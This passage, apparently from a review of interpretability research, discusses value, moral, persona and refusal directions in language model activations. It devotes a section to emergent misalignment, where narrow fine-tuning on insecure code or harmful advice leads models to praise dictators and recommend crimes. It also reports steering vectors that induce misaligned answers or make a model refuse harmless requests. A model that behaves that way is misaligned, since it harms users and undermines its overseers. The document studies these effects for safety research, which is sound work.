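| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 0.40 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Desired output | 0.12 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Desired output | 0.11 | 9.6 |
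| COLD-Steer | Desired output | 0.03 | 5.5 |

OPT and SphericalSteer change the model's choices about equally, but only SphericalSteer's vectors resemble the circle. This is another case of different vectors steering the same behaviour, so we can infer little about how the model organises values from how well a vector steers it. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the three methods that best fit the circle gained 18 to 20 points, while the three that optimise for output gained 6 to 7.5, so a better fit went with stronger steering in that model.

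With difference-in-means vectors, the correlation rose with model size in the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. It was only 0.24 in the assistant-trained version of the 9-billion-parameter model. Small differences between models may not mean much, because the paper gives both 0.37 and 0.50 for the same method on Llama-3.1-8B. Its p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, are also too small because the calculation assumes the 190 pairs are independent, even though each value appears in 19 of them. Shuffling the value labels many times would give a fairer test.

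An argument can carry several value labels, so neighbouring values may have similar vectors simply because they often share arguments. The researchers tested for this using a subset that favoured arguments with a single label. The correlations fell, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained.

Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that the vectors lie in a plane. For example, 20 vectors could each have 20% of their squared length in the plane of the circle and the other 80% in a direction of their own. Their cosines would be much too small but in the right order, so the rank correlation would be 1. After centring, the first two principal components would hold only 29% of the variance, and 17 would be needed to reach 90%. The test is therefore good evidence that the vectors contain a rough circle, but it does not measure how much of each vector lies in the circle's plane.

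*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, by Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, recovered the human value structure from embeddings of the wording of a standard questionnaire. Negative correlations between opposed values were difficult to obtain and required a special processing step. Much of the circle is therefore in how people describe values. Any model that represents those descriptions well will pick it up, so the circle doesn't have to come from anything the model itself values.

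Abootorabi and colleagues also tested whether steering towards one value affects the other 19 in the way the circle predicts. They steered towards each value in turn and recorded how the model's accuracy changed on the questions for every other value. Some vectors steer strongly in general and some values are easy to raise, so they subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. For the methods that start from activation differences, the remaining effects tended to be positive for compatible values and negative for opposed ones. The other methods showed almost no such pattern.

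The paper describes this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposed ones, but it subtracts the average effect, so the suppression is relative to that average. If steering towards caring raised the protection of nature by 8 points and dominance by 2, and the average effect was 5, the adjusted effects would be +3 and −3, even though dominance rose. The result shows that steering favours compatible values over opposed ones, but opposed values may not fall.

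### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment draws on the distinct concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It groups care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" concerns, which hold groups together. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm, in which case one might expect a single dominant direction.

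Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a control set about breaches of social convention. At every layer, they averaged the last-token activations for one foundation's scenarios and subtracted the average for either the other foundations' scenarios or the control set.

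To check these directions on natural text, the researchers scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They had not used these posts or labels to build the directions. For each foundation, they picked the layer that best separated the relevant posts from the baseline and measured how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other. In the seven models without assistant training, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a relevant post would score higher than a baseline one about 55% to 69% of the time. The directions carry over from tidy scenarios to ordinary posts, but they detect the foundations only weakly there, even though the researchers chose each layer using the same posts.

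Yu and colleagues take the separation between foundations as support for the pluralist theory over the harm-based one, but this inference depends on the contrast set. If each foundation's contrast set is the other four in equal numbers, anything all five share cancels out, and the five vectors add up to zero before rescaling. A harm direction could then be very strong in the activations and still be missing from every vector. The vectors that use breaches of convention as the contrast keep the shared part, so they are a fairer test of the harm-based theory.

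In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering along the foundation's vector changed the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire almost linearly with steering strength. Because this measure covers only the target foundation's score, it does not show whether the foundations can be controlled separately. Nothing in the activations indicates that five is the natural number of moral directions, and a foundation can contain finer structure. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a sparse autoencoder split care into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress. Across four models, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's vector had a stronger effect than steering with the vector itself in 17 of 20 cases.

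### Six moral directions with a common part

Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, on OLMo-2 1B. Each probe separated 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. From layer 6 onwards, the mean cosine between the six directions was 0.23 to 0.27, and every pair had a positive cosine. At a mean of 0.26, only about 38% of the vectors' combined squared length lies along one axis, so the directions have not collapsed into a single moral detector. The study also reported an effective dimension of 5, but this is not very informative because five is the maximum for six directions after centring.

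Noise tends to lower cosines, and 64 sentences are few for a probe with 2,049 parameters. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sentences, most of the new directions at these layers had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals. If six probes each had a cosine of 0.8 with the same noise-free direction, and their errors were independent, their cosines with each other would be about 0.64, far above 0.26. But resampling reuses the same sentences, so it may understate the noise. Training two care probes on separate halves of the care sentences would show how high a cosine to expect between probes for a single concern.

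The size of the common part also depends on the method. Difference-in-means directions had a mean cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for probes. Since every probe contrasts loaded text with neutral text, the common part could reflect only that difference. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and found a mean cosine of only 0.013. When the six concepts shared one pool of neutral sentences instead of each having its own matched set, the mean rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. A poor choice of contrast can therefore create a strong common direction among unrelated concepts.

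The common part remains after this control, but it may not be specifically moral. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and the study did not include a matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts. *Value Entanglement* found moral value mixed up with grammatical and economic value in many models, so the common part could plausibly reflect evaluation more broadly.

The six directions did not form the individualizing and binding groups. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which clustered together at 10 of 16 layers even though the theory puts them in different groups. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a p-value of 0.10. Abootorabi and colleagues used a slightly different list of six foundations and did find weak signs of the grouping. With difference-in-means vectors,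 cosines were about 0.10 higher between foundations in the same group than between foundations in different groups, in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Combining the foundations in pairs does not account for moral conflicts either. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, where care conflicts with authority. Averaged over layers, about 9% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of two other foundations. A dilemma direction therefore partly reflects its own foundations, but most of it lies outside their plane. Some of that remainder must be noise, because each dilemma had only 16 training pairs.

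### From abstract descriptions to concrete decisions

A direction learned from descriptions of equality might detect only the vocabulary of equality. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ten values, including equality, curiosity, patriotism and rest, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on abstract passages in which GPT-4o had rated every word's relevance to the value from 0 to 6. The probes used the output of a feed-forward block rather than the residual stream, so their directions are not directly comparable with the ones above.

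The probes transferred to concrete stories and explanations of decisions, where the matching probe scored higher than the probes for other values in all six models. One story for curiosity, for example, describes children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, without using the word "curiosity". The probes are therefore not simply detecting the value's name, but they may still be detecting subject matter, since stories about patriotism and stories about rest differ in much more than the value involved.

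Steering with the same directions worked only on concrete material. Adding a value's direction while the model read a story made it more likely to say the value was relevant. Adding it while the model read about a choice made it more likely to pick the option that fit the value. For abstract passages, the average probability of judging the value relevant stayed at about 50% at every steering strength.

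Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Abstract values may be stable anchors that guide concrete judgments but do not change under steering. Alternatively, the abstract passages may lie in "safe regions" of activation space, where shifting the activations has hardly any visible effect.

The choice of test items makes the second explanation more likely. The researchers removed stories and choices on which the model already had a firm answer, but they left such passages in the abstract test, where the model judged almost everything clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Suppose that steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", for every item:

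| Probability of "relevant" before steering | After steering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 99% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 2.7% |

If half the abstract passages start at 99% and half at 1%, steering can change their log-odds as much as it changes an undecided item's and still raise their average only from 50% to 51%. The flat line for abstract passages could therefore appear even if abstract and concrete values do not differ. Reporting changes in log-odds would help show whether this happened, as would testing abstract passages on which the model is unsure.

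### The case for many dimensions

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue that any short list of values will miss much of what models have learned. Established surveys describe human values with 6 to 19 dimensions, but the values people want models to respect range from human rights to professional etiquette. Their alternative, UniVaR, represents a model's values as a point in a deliberately high-dimensional space.

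To build UniVaR, researchers compiled 87 values from several theories, generated thousands of questions about them, and collected answers from 15 models in up to 25 languages. They translated all the answers into English to remove the language itself as a clue. Using eight of the models, they trained an encoder to place two sets of answers close together if they came from the same model in the same language, and far apart otherwise. On answers to new questions, UniVaR identified the right combination of model and language 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the best general-purpose encoder and under 1% for guessing. Its accuracy dropped to about 3% on questions unrelated to values, so it was not just recognising each model's writing style.

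This shows that answers to value questions vary in ways that general-purpose encoders mostly miss. It is weak evidence about the number of directions inside a model, because UniVaR uses finished answers, not hidden activations, and the dimension of its embedding is a design choice. Compressing the embedding to 2, 10 and 20 dimensions and repeating the identification test would show how many dimensions the embedding needs.

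The work on empathy provides stronger evidence, because it does use activations. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, started from a scheme that divides supportive replies into three components: reacting with emotion, interpreting the person's situation, and exploring it with questions. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they built a difference-in-means vector for each component. At layer 15, the cosines were similar in all three models:

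| Pair of components | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Emotional reaction and exploration | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Emotional reaction and interpretation | −0.32 to −0.25 |
| Exploration and interpretation | −0.53 to −0.45 |

A single empathy direction would make all three cosines strongly positive, so these results rule it out for this scheme. But the components are not independent. Steering Llama towards exploration raised its exploration score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered its emotional reaction score by 0.23. This may be partly because a question takes the place of a sympathetic remark in the reply, which would explain how steering along one vector can lower the other component's score even though the two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

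Three directions were still not enough to account for changes in empathy. When Ha and colleagues told the models to adopt personas, such as a cynical person or an engineer, the empathy scores changed, but the three directions together captured only about 3% of the squared change in activations. A persona affects much besides empathy, so most of the other 97% may be irrelevant. But although a cynical persona lowered the emotional reaction score by up to 0.74, no persona changed the activations' cosine with the corresponding vector by more than 0.055. On Llama and Mistral, steering moved the activations further along that vector than personas did for the same change in score. Steering with the vectors can control the components of empathy, but empathy can evidently change in other ways too.

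### Few dimensions, or as many as the theory supplied?

The studies of activations started from lists of 3 to 20 items, so none could have found more directions than its list contained. Finding distinct directions also does not show that the listed items are basic units, since texts about hospitals, courts and armies would give distinct directions too.

An informative test is to leave out one of Schwartz's 20 values, find the first two components of the other 19, and measure how much of the left-out value's direction lies in the plane of those components. The plane would contain all of it if the values formed a perfect circle, and almost none if their directions were all perpendicular to each other. Because of noise, the realistic maximum is the overlap between two directions for the same value, estimated from separate texts.

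Another test is to lengthen the list of values. If the values share a small space, the number of components should stay roughly constant as the list grows from 10 values to 20 and then to UniVaR's 87. If the number keeps growing with the list, even after correction for noise, it reflects how finely the theory divides values rather than a limit in the model.

Steering could show whether the extra dimensions matter for behaviour. A researcher could replace each value's vector with its projection onto the first two components, restore its original length, and steer with the result. If two components are enough, caring and dependability, which are neighbours on the circle, should be as easy to raise separately as with the full vectors. If steering towards either one now raises both equally, the discarded components contained the information that distinguished them.

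## Do character traits, refusal and broad misalignment reduce to a few directions?

Research on character starts from hundreds of roles and traits instead of a short list of values, so finding only a few directions is more informative there. An early paper on refusal and another on broad misalignment each reported a single direction, but later papers found that more than one was needed.

### A map of 275 characters

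*The Assistant Axis* maps the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. The researchers wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model marked whether each answer fully took on the role, took it on while still claiming to be an AI, or did not take it on. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers in each of the first two groups, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

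After centring, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors, depending on the model. If the 275 roles had nothing in common, reaching 70% would take about 190 components, so the number of roles does not explain the small count. The study's design partly explains it, because every role answered the same questions, and averaging therefore cancelled most differences in content and left mainly differences between characters.

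The persona components explained much less of the variation among individual replies. Across 18,777 assistant replies from real chats, they accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The paper suggests that the rest reflects content and syntax. A few dimensions can therefore describe most of the difference between two characters, but not most of what the model represents while playing either one.

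Different models' activation spaces have no common coordinates, so the researchers compared components indirectly. They measured how closely each role aligned with a component in each model, then correlated these values between models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | Fantastical characters to assistant-like ones |
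| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 | Collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, informal to systematic in Gemma |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 | Different in each model |

Only the first component is clearly the same in all three models. The default assistant lies within 3% of one end of the roles' range on this component, but well inside the range on each of the next nine. The Assistant Axis is the difference in means between the default assistant and the average role. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above 0.71. That is high, but at 0.71 only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The paper recommends using the difference in means for new models, because their first component may not separate the assistant from other characters.

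A version of the axis exists before assistant training, and researchers have held activations within a range on it to keep models in character. But the axis measures how far a character is from the assistant, not how good the character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. Across many roles, the score on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The far end of the axis also doesn't correspond to a single character. When the researchers steered models away from the assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life story, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often.

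### Competence and warmth

The meaning of the components depends on which characters are on the list. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different set, including refusing and frustrated personas, personas from particular cultures, and personas that write with emoji or in capitals. Its first component tracked how much the persona constrains behaviour, the second identity, and the third style.

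Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, started from traits instead of roles, using 385 scales with opposite poles such as cowardly and brave. For each scale, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out both poles in everyday scenarios, in the voice of fictional characters known for the trait, and subtracted the average activation for one pole from that for the other. The first component of these 385 directions explained 37% of the variance and the second 22%, while no other reached 10%. The first separates knowledgeable, diligent and precise from ignorant, lazy and vague, and the second separates warm and joyful from cold and miserable. Psychologists have long found the same two dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of each other.

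Geng and colleagues compared the model with people more closely using volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. They treated two traits as similar if characters rated high on one also tended to be rated high on the other. Across all pairs of traits, this similarity correlated with the similarity of the model's directions at 0.77, or 0.71 when near-synonyms were excluded.

Using named characters could have produced some of this agreement. If the model plays a villain to show cunning, it may also act cruelly, which would make the directions for cunning and cruelty more alike. On 220 traits for which the researchers could compare both methods, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635, so most of the agreement remained without them.

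The wording of the responses may also have influenced the directions. The model wrote different responses for the two poles, and the first component also runs from a small vocabulary to a big one, so part of "competence" may be a style of prose. The directions carry over to other texts to some extent. Scores on the quoted lines of 256 new characters had a median correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of those characters. But the researchers did not test whether the model uses this geometry, and 41% of the variance lies outside the two components.

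When *The Assistant Axis* repeated its analysis with 240 traits, the first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter, which mixes competence with warmth. Both studies may have found much the same plane with the axes rotated, but confirming this would require computing both sets of directions in one model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal once looked like the best example of a behavior that reduces to a single direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction largely controlled whether a chat model refused, and that strengthening it made models refuse even harmless requests. But they found this direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm.

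*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concern safety, such as hate speech or help with crime, and others concern requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person. One covers harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals tended to group together.

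These cosines may overstate how much the different kinds have in common, because 10 of the 11 directions have the same pool of harmless prompts as their contrast. In Reblitz-Richardson's control experiment, a shared pool gave even unrelated concepts a mean cosine of 0.53.

Steering with the different directions gave very similar results. The test prompts were chosen so that Gemma refused half of them before steering. With any of the 11 directions added, it refused at least 92%, whether or not a refusal was appropriate. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues found broadly the same pattern at lower steering strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which had almost no effect on the refusal rate.

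The directions did affect *how* the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies emphasizing that the model is not human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Safety directions produced replies about harm and illegality.

Perpendicular directions can all contribute to one weighted sum, as in the toy model of politeness. Suppose a model refuses when h_1 + h_2 + h_3 exceeds a threshold, where h_1 tracks danger, h_2 tracks tasks beyond the model's abilities, and h_3 tracks missing information. Steering by the same amount along any of the three has the same effect on whether the model refuses, but later layers can still use the separate coordinates to choose between a warning, an apology and a request for details.

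Using a sparse autoencoder, Joad and colleagues similarly found a small core of components that was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many others that appeared only with a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that wrongly refused harmless requests needed more components than harmful requests to explain 80% of their variance, and that their direction diverged from the one for harmful requests.

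Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions. An N-dimensional cone contains every combination

a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + … + a_N b_N

of N perpendicular directions b_i, where none of the coefficients a_i is negative and at least one is positive. The toy model of refusal has a three-dimensional cone of this kind for steering, since any such combination of its three directions raises the total. It nevertheless makes its decision with one weighted sum. The study's criteria were stricter than this, because they also involved projection removal, but the number of dimensions in a cone is still not a count of separate mechanisms.

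Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested independence directly. Two perpendicular directions at one layer can still interact, because later layers may use the component along one to change the component along the other. When they altered the activations along one refusal direction, the component along a perpendicular one changed in later layers. They then searched for directions where altering the activations along one leaves the components along the others unchanged at every layer. They found several, although the effect on refusal weakened as they added more. This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than either the cones or the low cosines.

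### How narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code in training as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

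*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations. The first is that bad code is evidence about its author. Someone who is reckless or malicious on one subject tends to be so on others, so a model that predicts text well may represent the author with the same features on every subject. Fine-tuning can make bad code more probable by shifting those features, which also changes the model's answers about medicine or politics. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) similarly describes the result as a broadly coherent "evil" persona.

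The second explanation is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour. It does not require the model to represent the author. If the first explanation is right, different harmful datasets should shift many of the same features, whereas under the second their effects could vary more.

### Similar directions after different training

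In their 2025 paper *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a misalignment direction common to several fine-tuned versions of one model, each trained on different data. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each version. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

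The direction also transferred between models. Projecting it out at every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing the same direction from two models with different training cut their rates by 90% and 78%. This is strong evidence that the models share something that affects their behaviour. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that the success of one direction does not rule out a representation with more dimensions.

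*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested whether the similarity extends to attention heads. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If five heads were picked at random for each model, the chance of even one head appearing in all three sets would be less than one in a thousand.

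The ranking has a weakness. The paper computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, written by the medical model, so the directions would be somewhat similar whatever the training had done. The effect on new answers is more convincing. When the researchers replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output, misalignment fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it in either model (the rates averaged 55.3% and 42.6%). The drop was smaller in the medical model, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and replacing random heads lowered the rate to 33.5%.

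### Code instead of advice

Medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of harmful answers to people who want advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity between misalignment directions depends on this format. They used insecure code and rewrote other datasets as code while keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about taste in music into a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. The table shows the mean cosine over layers between misalignment directions from models with different training.

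| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes, as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Medical advice, as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes, as code | −0.12 |

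The format affects the direction more than the subject does. Bad medical advice and a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos give very similar directions when both are in chat form, but two versions of the same medical content give directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 when one version is code.

Some of the difference could be noise. Changing the format also made training about half as effective at causing misalignment, on average, and a direction is harder to estimate from a model that misbehaves less. But noise would push the cosines towards 0, and the cosines between medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code were negative at every layer. Estimating the direction twice in each model, from separate sets of responses, would be a better check because it would show how high a cosine the method can give.

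Li and colleagues then removed directions from the OLMo model they had trained on bad medical advice. Without any removal, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

That increase may have occurred because projection removal sets the score along a direction to 0, even if the original score was safer. Suppose that positive scores on the code model's direction go with misalignment, and that the medical model typically scores −3. Removal then moves it 3 units towards misalignment. General disruption to the model is another possible cause. Li and colleagues counted only coherent answers, which makes this less likely, but removing a random direction would have been a useful control.

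These results show that no single direction represents misalignment in every fine-tuned model, and that removing one model's direction from another model can be harmful. They are compatible with a narrower version of Soligo and colleagues' finding, that models trained on similar kinds of data end up with similar directions.

Li and colleagues also dispute the persona explanation. They took 822 user prompts and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. When the researchers instead told the original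 models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models.

This is good evidence that narrow training does not switch the whole model to an evil character. It is weaker evidence about the number of directions, because the same correlation would appear if fine-tuning shifted activations in the same direction on every prompt, but further on prompts close to the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts after narrow fine-tuning. So within one model, at least some of the change is common to both sets of prompts.

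### The direction written and the direction read

Soligo and colleagues' own experiments also complicate the single-direction account. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training a small adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. The simplest kind of adapter adds a multiple of one fixed vector b to the activations, and the input determines the multiple. Nadaf reports that in Soligo and colleagues' model, b was almost perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, with a cosine of only 0.04. If misalignment were a single direction, one would expect b to point along it. The cosines of random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the two vectors were slightly closer than chance.

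An adapter can cause misalignment without writing along the direction that best reveals it. In a two-dimensional toy model, the adapter might add (1, 0), and a later layer respond to the first coordinate by adding (0, 1). Comparing aligned and misaligned responses after that layer could then give mostly the second vector. Two of Soligo and colleagues' results suggest such a connection. The downstream changes associated with the two directions had a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Projecting the difference-in-means direction out of the adapter's own output also reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%, so even the small overlap between the directions had some effect. The low cosine between the directions themselves is therefore evidence of different directions at different stages of one process, rather than of two unrelated causes.

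### A subspace shared by code and advice

Nadaf looked for shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The response's wording therefore could not explain the difference in activations, although it might in the studies of roles and traits. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the top four components for each subject.

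On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two subjects' subspaces was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Even the lowest overlap, between code and medicine, was 0.479. However, the random baseline is very easy to beat, and the same method gave an overlap of 0.801 for writing style. Nadaf also chose the number of dimensions, four, so the results don't show how many the model needs.

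Interventions provide better evidence that the subspace matters. Adding a vector from it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Projecting the subspace out throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but it also prevented the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. This still worked when Nadaf first removed the part the subspace shared with the assistant direction, so the result does not depend on the Assistant Axis.

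In an already misaligned model, projecting out the four-dimensional subspace that can produce misalignment removed only 36% of it (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Either other directions help sustain the misalignment, or the intervention was too weak to stop it.

The large overlap between code and advice is compatible with the cosines near 0 that Li and colleagues found, because two perpendicular directions can lie in the same subspace, just as north and east lie in the same plane. The original model could use one set of features for reckless authors of every kind, and different datasets could then shift different combinations of those features. Nadaf's three misaligned models can't be used to test this, because all of them were trained on harmful advice. A direct test would be to measure how much of the code models' misalignment directions lies inside the subspace.

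Misaligned behaviour may also have more than one dimension. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different profiles. A direction fitted to a judge's overall rating averages over these differences, so two models could get the same score while misbehaving in different ways.

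## Does a value direction stay the same from layer to layer?

Direct comparisons suggest that a value direction often changes almost completely within about ten layers, while the relations among several directions change much less. If a direction stayed the same throughout a model, researchers could find it once and use it at every layer. Most studies instead compute a new direction at each layer and report the layer where it works best, so we can learn little from their results about how similar the directions at different layers are.

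### How directions can move while their relations stay fixed

Suppose that between two layers the model applies the same rotation Q to every direction. A rotation matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I. If u and v are the directions for two values at the earlier layer, the later ones are Qu and Qv, and their dot product is

(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

Rotating u and v together by Q doesn't change the cosine between them. It doesn't change the scores either, because if the activation h becomes Qh, its score on the new direction is (Qh) · (Qu) = h · u. A direction recomputed at the later layer would therefore measure the value just as well as before, but reusing the old direction could give meaningless scores.

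Conversely, if all the dot products among a set of directions match at two layers, some rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) carries the earlier set onto the later one. Other linear maps generally change the angles between directions. For example, doubling the second coordinate turns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), which lowers their cosine from 0.6 to 0.35.

A transformer layer can only add to the residual stream, so it has to rotate a vector by adding another vector to it. To turn (1, 0) into (0.89, 0.46), it adds (−0.11, 0.46), which cancels part of the old signal and writes a new one. But a layer that adds (0, 0.51) and cancels nothing produces (1, 0.51), which points in almost the same direction as (0.89, 0.46). Both results have a cosine of 0.89 with the original, but the second still contains the original signal in full. If the layer copies every value into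 an unused part of the space in this way, at the same relative strength, it also preserves the relations among the values.

A low cosine similarity between layers means that the direction that best separates the classes has changed, but the model may still separate them along the old direction too. A researcher could test this by projecting later activations onto the old direction and checking whether the gap between the classes has shrunk.

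### How small turns add up

A cosine of 0.89 between neighbouring layers sounds like stability, but small turns compound. Write the direction at the next layer as

d_(l+1) = 0.89 d_l + 0.46 e_l

where e_l is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to d_l. If each e_l is also perpendicular to all the earlier directions, the turns are independent, and the cosine between directions n layers apart is 0.89ⁿ. That gives 0.63 after four layers and 0.31 after ten.

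Other patterns can also give a cosine similarity of 0.89 between adjacent layers. The direction could turn by 27° per layer in a single plane, or it could stay fixed while each layer's estimate of it has its own random error.

| Layers apart | Independent turns | Steady turn in one plane | Fixed direction, separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.32 | 0.89 |
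| 10 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Comparing only neighbouring layers can't distinguish these patterns, so the informative measurements are the ones between distant layers.

Those measurements should be compared with chance. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size, or 0.017 in 3,584 dimensions. A cosine of 0.31 is far above chance, but it means that only about 10% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

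### Measured drift in single directions

The clearest case is Qwen3-8B's axis for expected success, which becomes nearly perpendicular to its earlier direction around layer 13 and then changes little through the late layers. *The Value Axis* takes this as a sign that the representation emerges in the middle of the network. If so, the later direction is new rather than a rotated version of the early one. Subtracting two averages always produces a vector, even at a layer where the model does not yet represent whether it is succeeding, and that vector may reflect differences in wording or position between the two sets of tokens.

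*Geometric Evolution Maps* measured drift more broadly, for 17 concepts in 29 models without assistant training. For each concept, it divided the layers into regions, each containing a peak in how well the concept's examples separate from contrasting examples. It then compared the difference-in-means directions at the start and end of the dominant region. Across all 493 combinations of concept and model, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Estimation noise alone would have given about 0.970, so the direction does change. As with the value axis, though, some of the change may be one signal replacing another, because the region includes layers where the concept is still forming.

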